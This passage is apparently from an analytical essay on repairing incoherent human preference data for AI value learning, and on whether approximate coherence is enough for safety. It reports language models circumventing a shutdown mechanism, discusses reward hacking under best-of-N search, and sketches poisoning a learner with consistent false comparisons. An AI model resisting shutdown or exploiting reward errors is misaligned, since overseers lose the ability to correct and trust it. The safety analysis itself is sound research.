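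Deletion suits data with a few outright mistakes. It leaves all other answers intact, and the developer can list the answers it overrode. *Rankability and Linear Ordering Problem* (2022) criticises the method for using too little of the information in the data. For example, if each arrow stands for a majority of repeated answers and all arrows have equal weight, a 51 to 49 split counts as much as a 99 to 1 split.

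Scores are the better default for large, sparse data sets. They are fast to compute and can use the strength of each preference, while no fast deletion method has a useful guarantee when comparisons are missing. With eight answers and complete comparisons, exact deletion takes little compute, and the experiments so far don't show that either approach gives better results.

Keeping several orderings makes sense if something other than the cycle suggests different motives, such as answers that vary with the rater or the context. The learner then needs enough data for each ordering and a rule for when each one applies. Answers can also contradict each other only because the chosen model is too simple to represent the person's preferences, a case that *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) discusses. The right response then is a richer model, and asking more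 questions won't help.

A developer can also tolerate a limited amount of inconsistency. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) suggests a small margin, which allows either answer when two options are nearly equal, and an error budget, which allows up to a share $\varepsilon$ of all answers to be wrong. With 200 comparisons and a budget of 5%, the learner would keep every utility function that contradicts at most ten answers. To set the budget, the developer can estimate the error rate by asking some questions twice.

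### Ties, gaps and rival repairs

A repair need not produce a complete ordering, and forcing one may invent preferences. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) followed people's choices between lotteries over five rounds and let them leave choices undecided. The share who picked a lottery that was plainly worse than another fell from 7% to 3%, but the share who left choices undecided did not change. Some people may rank a pair after more thought, while others hold that the two options can't be ranked. A questionnaire should therefore offer "equally good" and "can't compare" as separate answers.

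Incoherent preferences may have a huge number of equally good repairs. Fagiolo, Baioletti and Santucci (2026), in *Linear Ordering Problem*, cite a study of 50 real tables of trade between industries, each covering 44 to 79 of them. Every table had more than one best ordering, and 21 had more than 500,000. In their own experiment, Fagiolo and his co-authors deleted numbers one at a time from tables with ten entries to order, and checked all 3.6 million orderings after each deletion. The number of best orderings grew exponentially with the share of missing data. These are economic data, but the mathematical problem is the same, so sparse preference data should have many rival repairs too.

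Fagiolo and colleagues suggest showing people 5 to 15 orderings that differ from each other as much as possible. *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (2021) gives an integer program that finds the two orderings that differ most among those tied for best, without listing the others. *Diversity in Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2021) also allows orderings that are slightly worse than the best. Including these can matter because they may be so numerous that, as a group, they are more likely than the best ones, even though each extra contradiction makes an ordering nine times less likely at an error rate of 10%.

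In a tournament, two best repairs that each reverse $k$ comparisons can disagree on at most $2k$ pairs. If $k$ is small, they agree on most of the ordering, though a single option can still rank much higher in one than in the other, as C does in the running example.

A developer who only wants to know which pairs are in dispute doesn't need to list all the best repairs. The developer can find one best repair, then, for each pair, force the opposite order and solve the problem again. If the number of contradictions rises, all best repairs agree on that pair. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so this means solving the problem at most 28 more times.

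### Returning disputed pairs to people

Cycles are a good guide to which questions to ask again. If a person has a coherent ordering but answers each comparison wrongly with independent probability $p$, a comparison in an isolated cyclic triple is wrong with probability $(1+p)/3$. When $p$ is 10%, this is about 37%, so repeating these comparisons finds mistakes nearly four times as often as repeating random ones.

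In the running example, the best questions to ask again are A against C and C against E, the two comparisons that fit HodgeRank's scores worst. If the person repeats both original answers, none of the five smallest repairs keeps them both. The smallest repair that does keep both reverses three comparisons and gives, for example, the order B, E, C, A, D.

Language models that act as agents have trouble judging when a question is necessary. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6-Astra 4,320 tasks in which it had to act, ask, or propose a change to the constraints. It chose correctly 93% of the time, and 303 of its 321 errors were on tasks where it could simply have acted. The researchers also tested matched pairs of tasks in which only one task called for a question or a change. Spelling out the required form of the response raised the share of pairs with both decisions correct from 77% to 98%. The tasks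 were small enough for an exact solver, so a developer could compute when to ask instead of leaving the decision to the model.

People rechecking a preference also need more information than the original question gave them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues compared ways of checking preference data before training a reward model. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human checking raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, the score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. It rose by 1.1 when they also had guidelines for each comparison, and by 3.2 when they could use search engines and other tools as well.

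### The cost of interaction

Each answer to a two-way question can at best halve the number of candidate orderings. Picking one of 500,000 candidates therefore takes at least 19 answers, and ordering 1,000 options from scratch takes at least 8,530.

Correcting a system through behaviour has a different drawback. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose deliberate side decides whether to open an item and whose impulsive side decides how long to stay. Item $a$ holds everyone's attention longer than item $b$, but this user gets more value from $b$. The algorithm maximises time spent, and many other users do prefer $a$.

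By refusing $a$, the user can reveal what she wants, but she loses its value $r(a)$ once. Let $\gamma$ be the factor by which she discounts each further step. Always accepting $a$ is worth $r(a)/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing once and getting $b$ from then on is worth $\gamma\, r(b)/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing pays only if $\gamma > r(a)/r(b)$, which is the same as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r(b)}{r(b)-r(a)}.$$

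The left-hand side is roughly the number of steps she looks ahead. If $b$ is worth 10 to her and $a$ is worth 9, she must look more than ten steps ahead. Otherwise she keeps accepting $a$, and the algorithm keeps recommending it. Shirali proves that this threshold applies when other users' interests outweigh hers in the algorithm's calculations. If enough users want what she wants, the algorithm recommends $b$ from the start.

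This becomes easier if users can do something visible that takes a little effort, such as clicking a button to show that they don't want an item. The user can then reveal her interests by clicking and still open $a$ some of the time. If $a$ holds her attention twice as long as $b$ and the click lowers her payoff by 0.5, the threshold falls from ten steps to six. The model assumes that users know what is good for them and that the algorithm already has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves, so correcting a real system may well be harder.

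### Preferences about preferences

People may have views on how to resolve their own contradictions. Leonard Savage, who developed a set of axioms for expected utility, first answered the Allais questions as most people do. *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts that he changed his answer when he saw that it violated his axioms.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people revise choices that conflict with axioms they endorse. Participants first reported which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with incentives to answer truthfully. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that violated those axioms. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to do so.

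The evidence supports asking people before repairing a violation, but not repairing every violation. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that people who keep their original choices may consider them rational, and that existing experiments all involve some degree of teaching or preaching. Varaine's replication examines differences between axioms. These differences matter because someone may want to avoid preference cycles but see nothing wrong with their Allais choices.

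A commenter on niplav's earlier draft suggested using such higher-order preferences as constraints on the repair. For example, a person could mark certain answers that no repair may reverse, or give answers about safety priority over answers about style. Phung and Hamel's method already accepts such fixed pairs. The fixed pairs must not form a cycle among themselves, and respecting them may mean dropping more of the other comparisons.

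The main danger is that asking people to resolve a contradiction changes what they prefer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants to abstract values. They cite evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Preferences over disputed pairs are likely to be weak or uncertain, so the questioning itself may produce a coherent answer. One check is to show the contradiction to only half of the people and compare their answers with the other half's.

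Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to higher-order preferences too, since a learner also has to infer them from behaviour. Giving more weight to considered answers is a normative assumption, though a reasonable one.

### Signs of a failed repair

Equally good repairs can rank some options differently. A developer can check for this by shuffling the options, repairing the data again, and seeing whether the top answer changes. If it does, the data don't determine the top answer. Approximate methods vary even more. Fagiolo and colleagues found that neither of two leading methods consistently returned the same set of orderings on one example with 300 options.

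If a repair erases minority views, its deletions will be concentrated on a few people. If a tenth of the raters gave half of the deleted answers, those raters are either careless or hold a different opinion, and asking them again can show which. Someone who errs 10% of the time will repeat a mistaken answer 10% of the time and a genuine preference 90% of the time. The deleted comparisons are always consistent with each other, because they all fit the reverse of the repaired ordering, so checking their consistency doesn't help.

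Relabelling can harm minority views more than deletion does. Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of comparisons they had rejected and added them to the training data, which raised one reward model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing a label works well when the original was wrong. On a matter of taste, however, it turns a minority's answer into another vote for the majority, and the model would score higher for this on a benchmark whose labels follow the majority.

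Measuring disagreement before the repair helps prevent this. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) describes measures of how diverse or polarised a group's preferences are, and many of these measures require complete rankings. Difficult tasks lower the quality of people's answers, so it may be better to have each rater rank a few options completely than to spread their comparisons over many options.

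A repair that removes real information will predict new answers less well. The developer can't detect this from the share of comparisons that fit the repaired ordering, because the repair method picks the ordering that maximises that share. Even when three options form a cycle, an ordering can fit two of the three comparisons. The developer has to test the repair on comparisons that were set aside beforehand and left unrepaired, since deleting contradictions from the test data would raise agreement automatically. With 1,000 test comparisons and agreement near 70%, agreement varies by about 1.4 percentage points by chance, so it is better to look only at the test comparisons on which the repaired ordering and the ranking by wins disagree. If the ranking by wins is right more often on those, the developer should discard the repair.

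## Whether approximate coherence is enough for safety

A developer who repairs only the contradictions that affect decisions gets an approximately coherent learner. Whether that is safe depends on how much damage the remaining contradictions can do and whether coherence protects against the most serious failures at all.

### Losses that shrink with incoherence

Philosophers have worked out the case for approximate coherence most fully for beliefs. Credences, or degrees of belief, are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Incoherent credences expose a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each seem fair but together guarantee a loss. Money pumps exploit incoherent preferences in a similar way.

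Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* discusses a person who has credence 0.2 that a coin will land heads and credence 0.2 that it will land tails. This person considers 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and for one that pays a dollar on tails. A gambler who buys both tickets from them pays 40 cents and collects a dollar however the coin lands, so the person loses 60 cents. If both credences were 0.4, the loss would be only 20 cents.

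De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, give the general rule. Let $c(A_i)$ be the person's credence in the statement $A_i$. If no bet has a stake above one dollar, the largest guaranteed loss in dollars is

$$\min_{c^* \text{ coherent}} \sum_i |c(A_i) - c^*(A_i)|,$$

which is the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent. In the coin example, the two credences should add up to 1 but add up to 0.4, so the total change is 0.6. Going half of the way to coherence halves the loss. Julia Staffel concludes that a step toward coherence can be worth taking even for someone who will never get all the way there.

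*Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) expresses the loss as a rate by dividing it by the money that one side must set aside to cover the bets. The gambler sets aside 40 cents and gains 60, a guaranteed profit of 150%. The person sets aside 160 cents, 80 for each ticket, and loses 37.5% of it. In *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), the same researchers prove that new judgments need not increase the rate. If the person must now price a ticket that pays ten dollars on heads, any price between two and eight dollars leaves the gambler's best rate of profit at 150%.

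The money pump index similarly measures incoherence in purchases. If approximate repair brings such a measure close to zero, a trader can extract very little from each exchange, and further repair may not be worth the computation.

### Small losses that repeat

All of these measures limit the loss from one set of bets or one trip around a cycle, but not the total loss. De Bona and Staffel point out that without a cap on the stakes, a gambler can make the guaranteed loss as large as they like. Repetition has the same effect. A money pump that takes a cent for each of three swaps takes $30,000 in a million rounds, which an automated system making a thousand swaps a second would complete in 50 minutes. With a loss of $\delta$ per round, the total after $T$ rounds is $T\delta$, so if $\delta$ is ten times smaller, the same total loss takes ten times as many rounds.

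The learner's total loss stays bounded if it permanently drops one preference from every cycle that has cost it money. Ten options form 45 pairs, and it can drop the preference for each pair only once, so it can lose at most 45 times. If the learner instead becomes more coherent gradually, its losses must shrink fast enough to keep the total bounded. Losses of $1/t$ cents in round $t$ add up without limit, while losses of $1/t^2$ cents never add up to more than 1.65 cents.

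A trader also has to find a cycle to exploit. This is easy if the comparisons are explicit, because the polynomial-time method for computing the largest money pump index also identifies the cycle. If the preferences follow from conditional rules, the trader faces the same difficulty that stops a developer from checking the rules. This isn't strong protection, though, because the trader needs only one cycle, while the developer has to rule out all of them.

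Learning can also add new incoherence. De Bona and Staffel describe a person with coherent credences of 0.8 in B and 0.4 in A and B together, who should believe A to degree 0.5 after learning B. If the person plans to believe it only to degree 0.4, a bookmaker who knows the plan can arrange bets that lose the person eight cents whether or not B is true. De Bona and Staffel propose that incoherent people should choose updating plans that don't increase the loss a bookmaker could guarantee. The decision scientist Babic objects to comparing incoherent people at all, because how incoherent they become depends partly on which data they receive. A low measure of incoherence after one repair therefore doesn't guarantee that a value learner's incoherence will stay low, and the developer has to measure it again as new data arrive.

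### Less exploitable and worse at deciding

Konek raises a different objection, which is that people can become harder to exploit while making worse decisions. Suppose the person in the coin example knows that the coin lands heads 20% of the time, and has to choose between two bets:

| Bet | Heads | Tails | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If the person relies on their credence of 0.2 in heads, they choose G, which is correct. The nearest coherent credences by squared distance are 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails. Adopting these removes the Dutch book but makes the person choose F. Credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails would also remove the Dutch book, and the person would still choose G.

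Both repairs change the credences by a total of 0.6, so they are equally small by De Bona and Staffel's measure. Only the evidence about the coin favours one of them. The same problem arises with the draft answers, because each of the five smallest repairs removes every cycle but only some rank C as the best draft. Konek keeps Staffel's general strategy but replaces exploitability with measures of how well credences guide decisions. Some ways of approaching coherence improve both accuracy and guidance if the two measures are similar enough.

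### Errors that a search finds

A learner can be perfectly coherent and have the wrong values. Any list of scores is coherent, even one that ranks every option in the wrong order. An account of human behaviour in which people want the opposite of what they choose is also coherent.

Small errors become serious when a system searches for the option with the highest score. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes $N$ answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Suppose 99% of the model's answers have true values spread evenly between 0 and 0.99, and the reward model scores them exactly right. The other 1% are worthless, but the reward model scores them above all the rest. The search then returns a worthless answer whenever it meets one, and the average true value of the chosen answer is

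$$\frac{N}{N+1} \cdot 0.99^{N+1}.$$

| Answers sampled | Chance of meeting an overrated answer | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | Below 0.0001 |

Searching helps at first, because most high scores are deserved. Searching beyond about ten answers does more harm than good. No coherence test would find anything wrong with this reward model, and a spot check of 50 random answers would miss the problem 61% of the time.

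Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove general results of this kind. They measure the reward model's error by $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared error over the answers that the language model normally gives. They also use a coverage number $C$, which is large if good answers are rare. If the ideal is to give one particular answer, and the model gives it with probability $q$, then $C = 1/q$. For every method of choosing among sampled answers, there are cases where the choice falls short of the ideal by at least

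$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the typical error is 0.1 and the model gives the ideal answer one time in a hundred, the shortfall is 0.25. Best-of-N sampling can do worse. Huang and colleagues construct cases where its shortfall grows roughly as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. With the same error of 0.1, $\varepsilon^2$ is about 0.01, so this expression reaches 1, the whole range of values, at $N = 100$.

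### When a small error is harmless

These theorems concern the average error over typical answers. If instead every score is within $\delta$ of the true value, the option with the highest score is at most $2\delta$ worse than the best one, however long the search. In the worst case, the chosen option is overrated by $\delta$ and the best one is underrated by $\delta$. Developers can rarely establish that every score is this accurate, because they can't check every possible answer.

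Limiting the search also helps. Huang and colleagues show that with a well-chosen $N$, the shortfall of best-of-N sampling shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, apart from coverage and logarithmic factors. They also give a method that limits how much a high score can raise an answer's chance of being chosen. Its shortfall is at most a constant times $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which matches the lower bound, and this guarantee holds however many answers are sampled. But the best setting depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer may not know.

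A longer search doesn't always give worse answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the average true value changes direction at most once as the search gets longer. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's method for finding the turning point needs true scores for a sample of answers, so it still depends on collecting reliable judgments.

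On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of several language models under best-of-$N$ sampling first rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while the accuracy of their cautious method held steady. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K, along with a method that kept improving as $N$ grew by lowering the scores of answers that look unlike typical ones. The decline is easy to see in mathematics because developers can check the answers, but they might not notice it on questions of taste or ethics.

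Some errors, such as overrating every answer to a prompt by the same amount, don't affect choices. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on score differences between answers to the same prompt removes these errors, while training on the scores themselves can leave an error that more data won't remove. When scores are weighted sums of features, neither approach is always better, because the differences can be harder to estimate.

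Coherence is not enough for safety, but a system that searches among options still needs some of it. Suppose a learner prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and chooses by comparing two options, then comparing the winner with the third. If it compares A and B first, it ends up with C. If it starts with B and C, it ends up with A, and if it starts with C and A, it ends up with B. Anyone who controls the order of the comparisons can therefore determine the result without changing the learner's preferences.

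### Coherence and the off switch

Others argue that full coherence could make an AI system less safe. Their arguments start from the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its work well. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes two theorems about this problem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. An agent that prefers the button pressed or prefers it unpressed will try to bring about the state it prefers, and an agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference.

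For example, suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 0, and expects someone to press the shutdown button with probability ½. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 on average. If disabling the button lowers the agent's payoff by 1, disabling it is worth 9. A developer could make the agent indifferent by raising the value of shutdown to 10, but if the agent then gets a task worth 11, it again has a reason to avoid shutdown. If the task is worth only 9, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed.

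Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences instead. It would have preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times. Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent because a small improvement to one outcome doesn't make the agent prefer it. The agent compares two actions separately for each possible shutdown time, and rejects an action that is worse for some times and better for none. Disabling the shutdown button leaves the agent worse off by 1 whether it finishes its task or gets shut down anyway, so the agent doesn't disable it. It still prefers good work to bad work when the shutdown time is the same, so it can remain useful.

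There is some evidence that the problem is real. In experiments cited by Benavoli and colleagues, Schlatter and co-authors warned language models that starting the next task would lead to their shutdown. Several models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented the shutdown mechanism and kept working. But the models may just have learned to finish tasks. The behaviour doesn't show that they had coherent preferences about shutdown, or that removing such preferences would have changed it.

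### Do incomplete preferences lead to losses?

Thornley argues that no theorem proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or else lose something it values. People often cite "coherence theorems" as proof of this, and conclude that a capable agent can't keep its preferences incomplete. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes completeness as an axiom and doesn't address what happens to an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

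The usual argument for completeness is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them. If it starts with A+, it may swap A+ for B, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B, and then swap B for A. Each swap was permissible, but the agent now has A, which it likes less than the A+ it could have kept.

Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that had given up A+ would then refuse A. Following the rule takes little computation, only one comparison for each option the agent has declined. But it requires a reliable memory, and a system that restarts without its memory can be exploited again.

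The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments, holds that a rational choice should depend only on what is still ahead. Under Thornley's rule, two agents with the same preferences and the same options may have to choose differently because one of them once owned A+. Gustafsson's principle may be a good reason to call the rule irrational, but the threat of losing money doesn't support the principle, because an agent that follows the rule avoids the loss. For safety, it matters more whether developers can train an agent to follow the rule and whether further training would undo it.

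Another worry is that the rule gradually makes the agent's preferences complete. After swapping A+ for B, the agent acts as if it preferred B to A. It can still swap B back for A+, so its preferences don't become complete, but its past choices do restrict later ones. In the shutdown case, an agent that has turned down a long run worth 10 for an early shutdown would refuse a long run worth 9. These restrictions can only stop the agent from accepting an option, and never give it a reason to give anything up to get one.

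Incomplete preferences also affect the data that learners receive. Most developers require raters to pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person who has to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the learner, since they may answer differently each time. Their answers can also form cycles. If someone prefers A+ to A, can't compare either with B, and tosses a coin when forced to choose, then a quarter of the time they will pick A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+. A repair would treat this cycle as the person's mistake, even though it arose because the questionnaire didn't offer "can't compare" as an answer.

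### Uncertainty and strict priority

An agent with complete preferences can also have a reason to accept oversight. Suppose a robot thinks an action is worth 10 to its user with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. Asking a user who always decides correctly is worth 6, because the user blocks the action when it would do harm. If the user decides wrongly with probability $q$, asking is worth $6 - 10q$, which is better than acting without asking when $q$ is below 40%.

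Now suppose the robot replaces its uncertainty with the single estimate 2. It expects 2 from acting and $2(1-q)$ from asking, so acting is better if there is any chance that the user makes a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when users are not fully rational, a robot will stay under their supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about what they want. Both robots maximise expected utility, so the danger in this example comes from false certainty. A robot that keeps learning will tend to become more certain, and may become certain of the wrong values.

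For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose lexical priority. The agent first compares actions by whether they respect a shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. This violates the continuity axiom, because no gain on the task, however large or likely, can make up for ignoring the instruction. A finite penalty would not guarantee compliance, since an agent that faces a penalty of 1,000 for ignoring the instruction will still ignore it if doing so gains 1,001 on the task.

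A learner can't discover a strict priority on shutdown from a finite number of choices between guaranteed outcomes, because a weighted sum with a large enough weight on shutdown fits them equally well, so the developer has to build the priority in. Strict priority also causes trouble when actions affect the probability of obeying. If every action changes that probability at least slightly, there are no ties, and the agent never considers its task.

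A fix that ignores tiny differences in risk, for example by treating differences below one in a million as ties, can create cycles in the agent's preferences.

| Action | Risk of ignoring a shutdown instruction | Value of the task |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0.6 in a million | 2 |
| Z | 1.2 in a million | 3 |

The agent prefers Y to X and Z to Y for their task value, but prefers X to Z for safety. A series of seemingly harmless trades could lead it from X to Z. A fixed ceiling on risk works better. If the agent rejects every action with a risk above one in a million and ranks the rest by task value, it chooses Y and its preferences form no cycle.

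### Is verification impossible?

Some writers argue that computational complexity rules out safe AI much more generally. The most ambitious of these arguments, *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), assumes that a capable system can represent any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, and that it counts as safe only if it is safe on every possible input. The paper also assumes that more error never reduces risk, and that society tolerates less risk as systems become more powerful.

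Yao proves that deciding whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a system that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. So the system is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true, and checking this is a standard coNP-complete problem.

The result covers much less than Yao claims. It still holds if the developer tolerates some errors, but only if the tolerated error rate is below the smallest nonzero error rate possible. For a system with $m$ yes-or-no inputs, with all combinations equally likely, that minimum is $1/2^m$, which shrinks quickly as systems grow. With 30 inputs it is already slightly below one in a billion, and with 100 it is below $10^{-30}$. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a tolerance of one error in a billion in systems this large, although Yao argues that it does for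 complex systems.

A developer can test that standard by sampling. About three billion random inputs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, however complex the system is. This takes a lot of computation, and it only works if the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use. The standard is this strict because, as Yao calculates, a system that makes a thousand decisions a second at this error rate would still fail about every 12 days.

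Yao's geometric argument is weaker. Yao claims that safe settings of a neural network have zero volume among all possible settings, so training will almost never reach them. The proof sketch relies on the boundary between safe and unsafe settings being infinitely thin, but a thin boundary can enclose a large region. A network that refuses every request by a wide margin will still refuse after any small change to its weights, so at least some safe settings have positive volume. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies met the safety threshold. At that rate, about 800 random draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one policy that meets it.

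Yao gives a serious reason for studying worst cases: a capable system searches for unusual situations instead of meeting them at random. The best-of-N example supports this, because an error that affects 1% of answers hardly matters if the system picks one at random but ruins the results if it searches through a thousand.

### Rare failures at scale

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a broader argument and proves no theorems of his own. He argues that human values don't define a single fixed target, that nobody can guarantee a system will meet even a well-defined target in every situation, and that systems that do meet it could still seriously harm societies. For the second claim, he cites results on the hardness of verifying neural networks and of filtering harmful requests. He concedes that these results concern the worst case and that narrow,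 well-specified problems may be solvable. He therefore argues only against general guarantees, a weaker conclusion than his title suggests.

Großmann also considers the reply that approximate alignment may be good enough. He agrees that many uses don't require perfection, but points out that rare failures add up and can spread when AI systems copy themselves or interact. If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of an irreversible failure, a million uses have a 63% chance of at least one. This accumulation matters less for failures that people can detect and correct, because the total harm grows only in proportion to use, as do the benefits. How much imperfection is acceptable therefore depends on the worst harm a single failure could cause, which no measure of incoherence captures.

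Großmann's third claim is that agents that each behave well can behave badly as a group, just as majority voting among raters with coherent preferences can produce cyclic ones. He cites a study by Shen and co-authors in which organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

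### Hard problems and actual preferences

None of these results shows that people's actual preferences are hard to repair. The hardness proofs rely on specially built inputs, such as preferences that encode a planning problem, and nobody forms their preferences this way. Phung and Hamel's success with real rankings is encouraging. The claimed RLHF trilemma has the same weakness as the hardness proofs, because it also relies on worst cases to support a claim about systems in use.

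Someone who wanted to mislead a learner could submit comparisons that are hard to repair. The developer would then have to use an approximate method, and the attacker might be able to predict its mistakes. An easier attack is to submit false comparisons that agree with each other. These would contain no cycle, so they would pass every coherence check, and a faster repair algorithm would not help find them.
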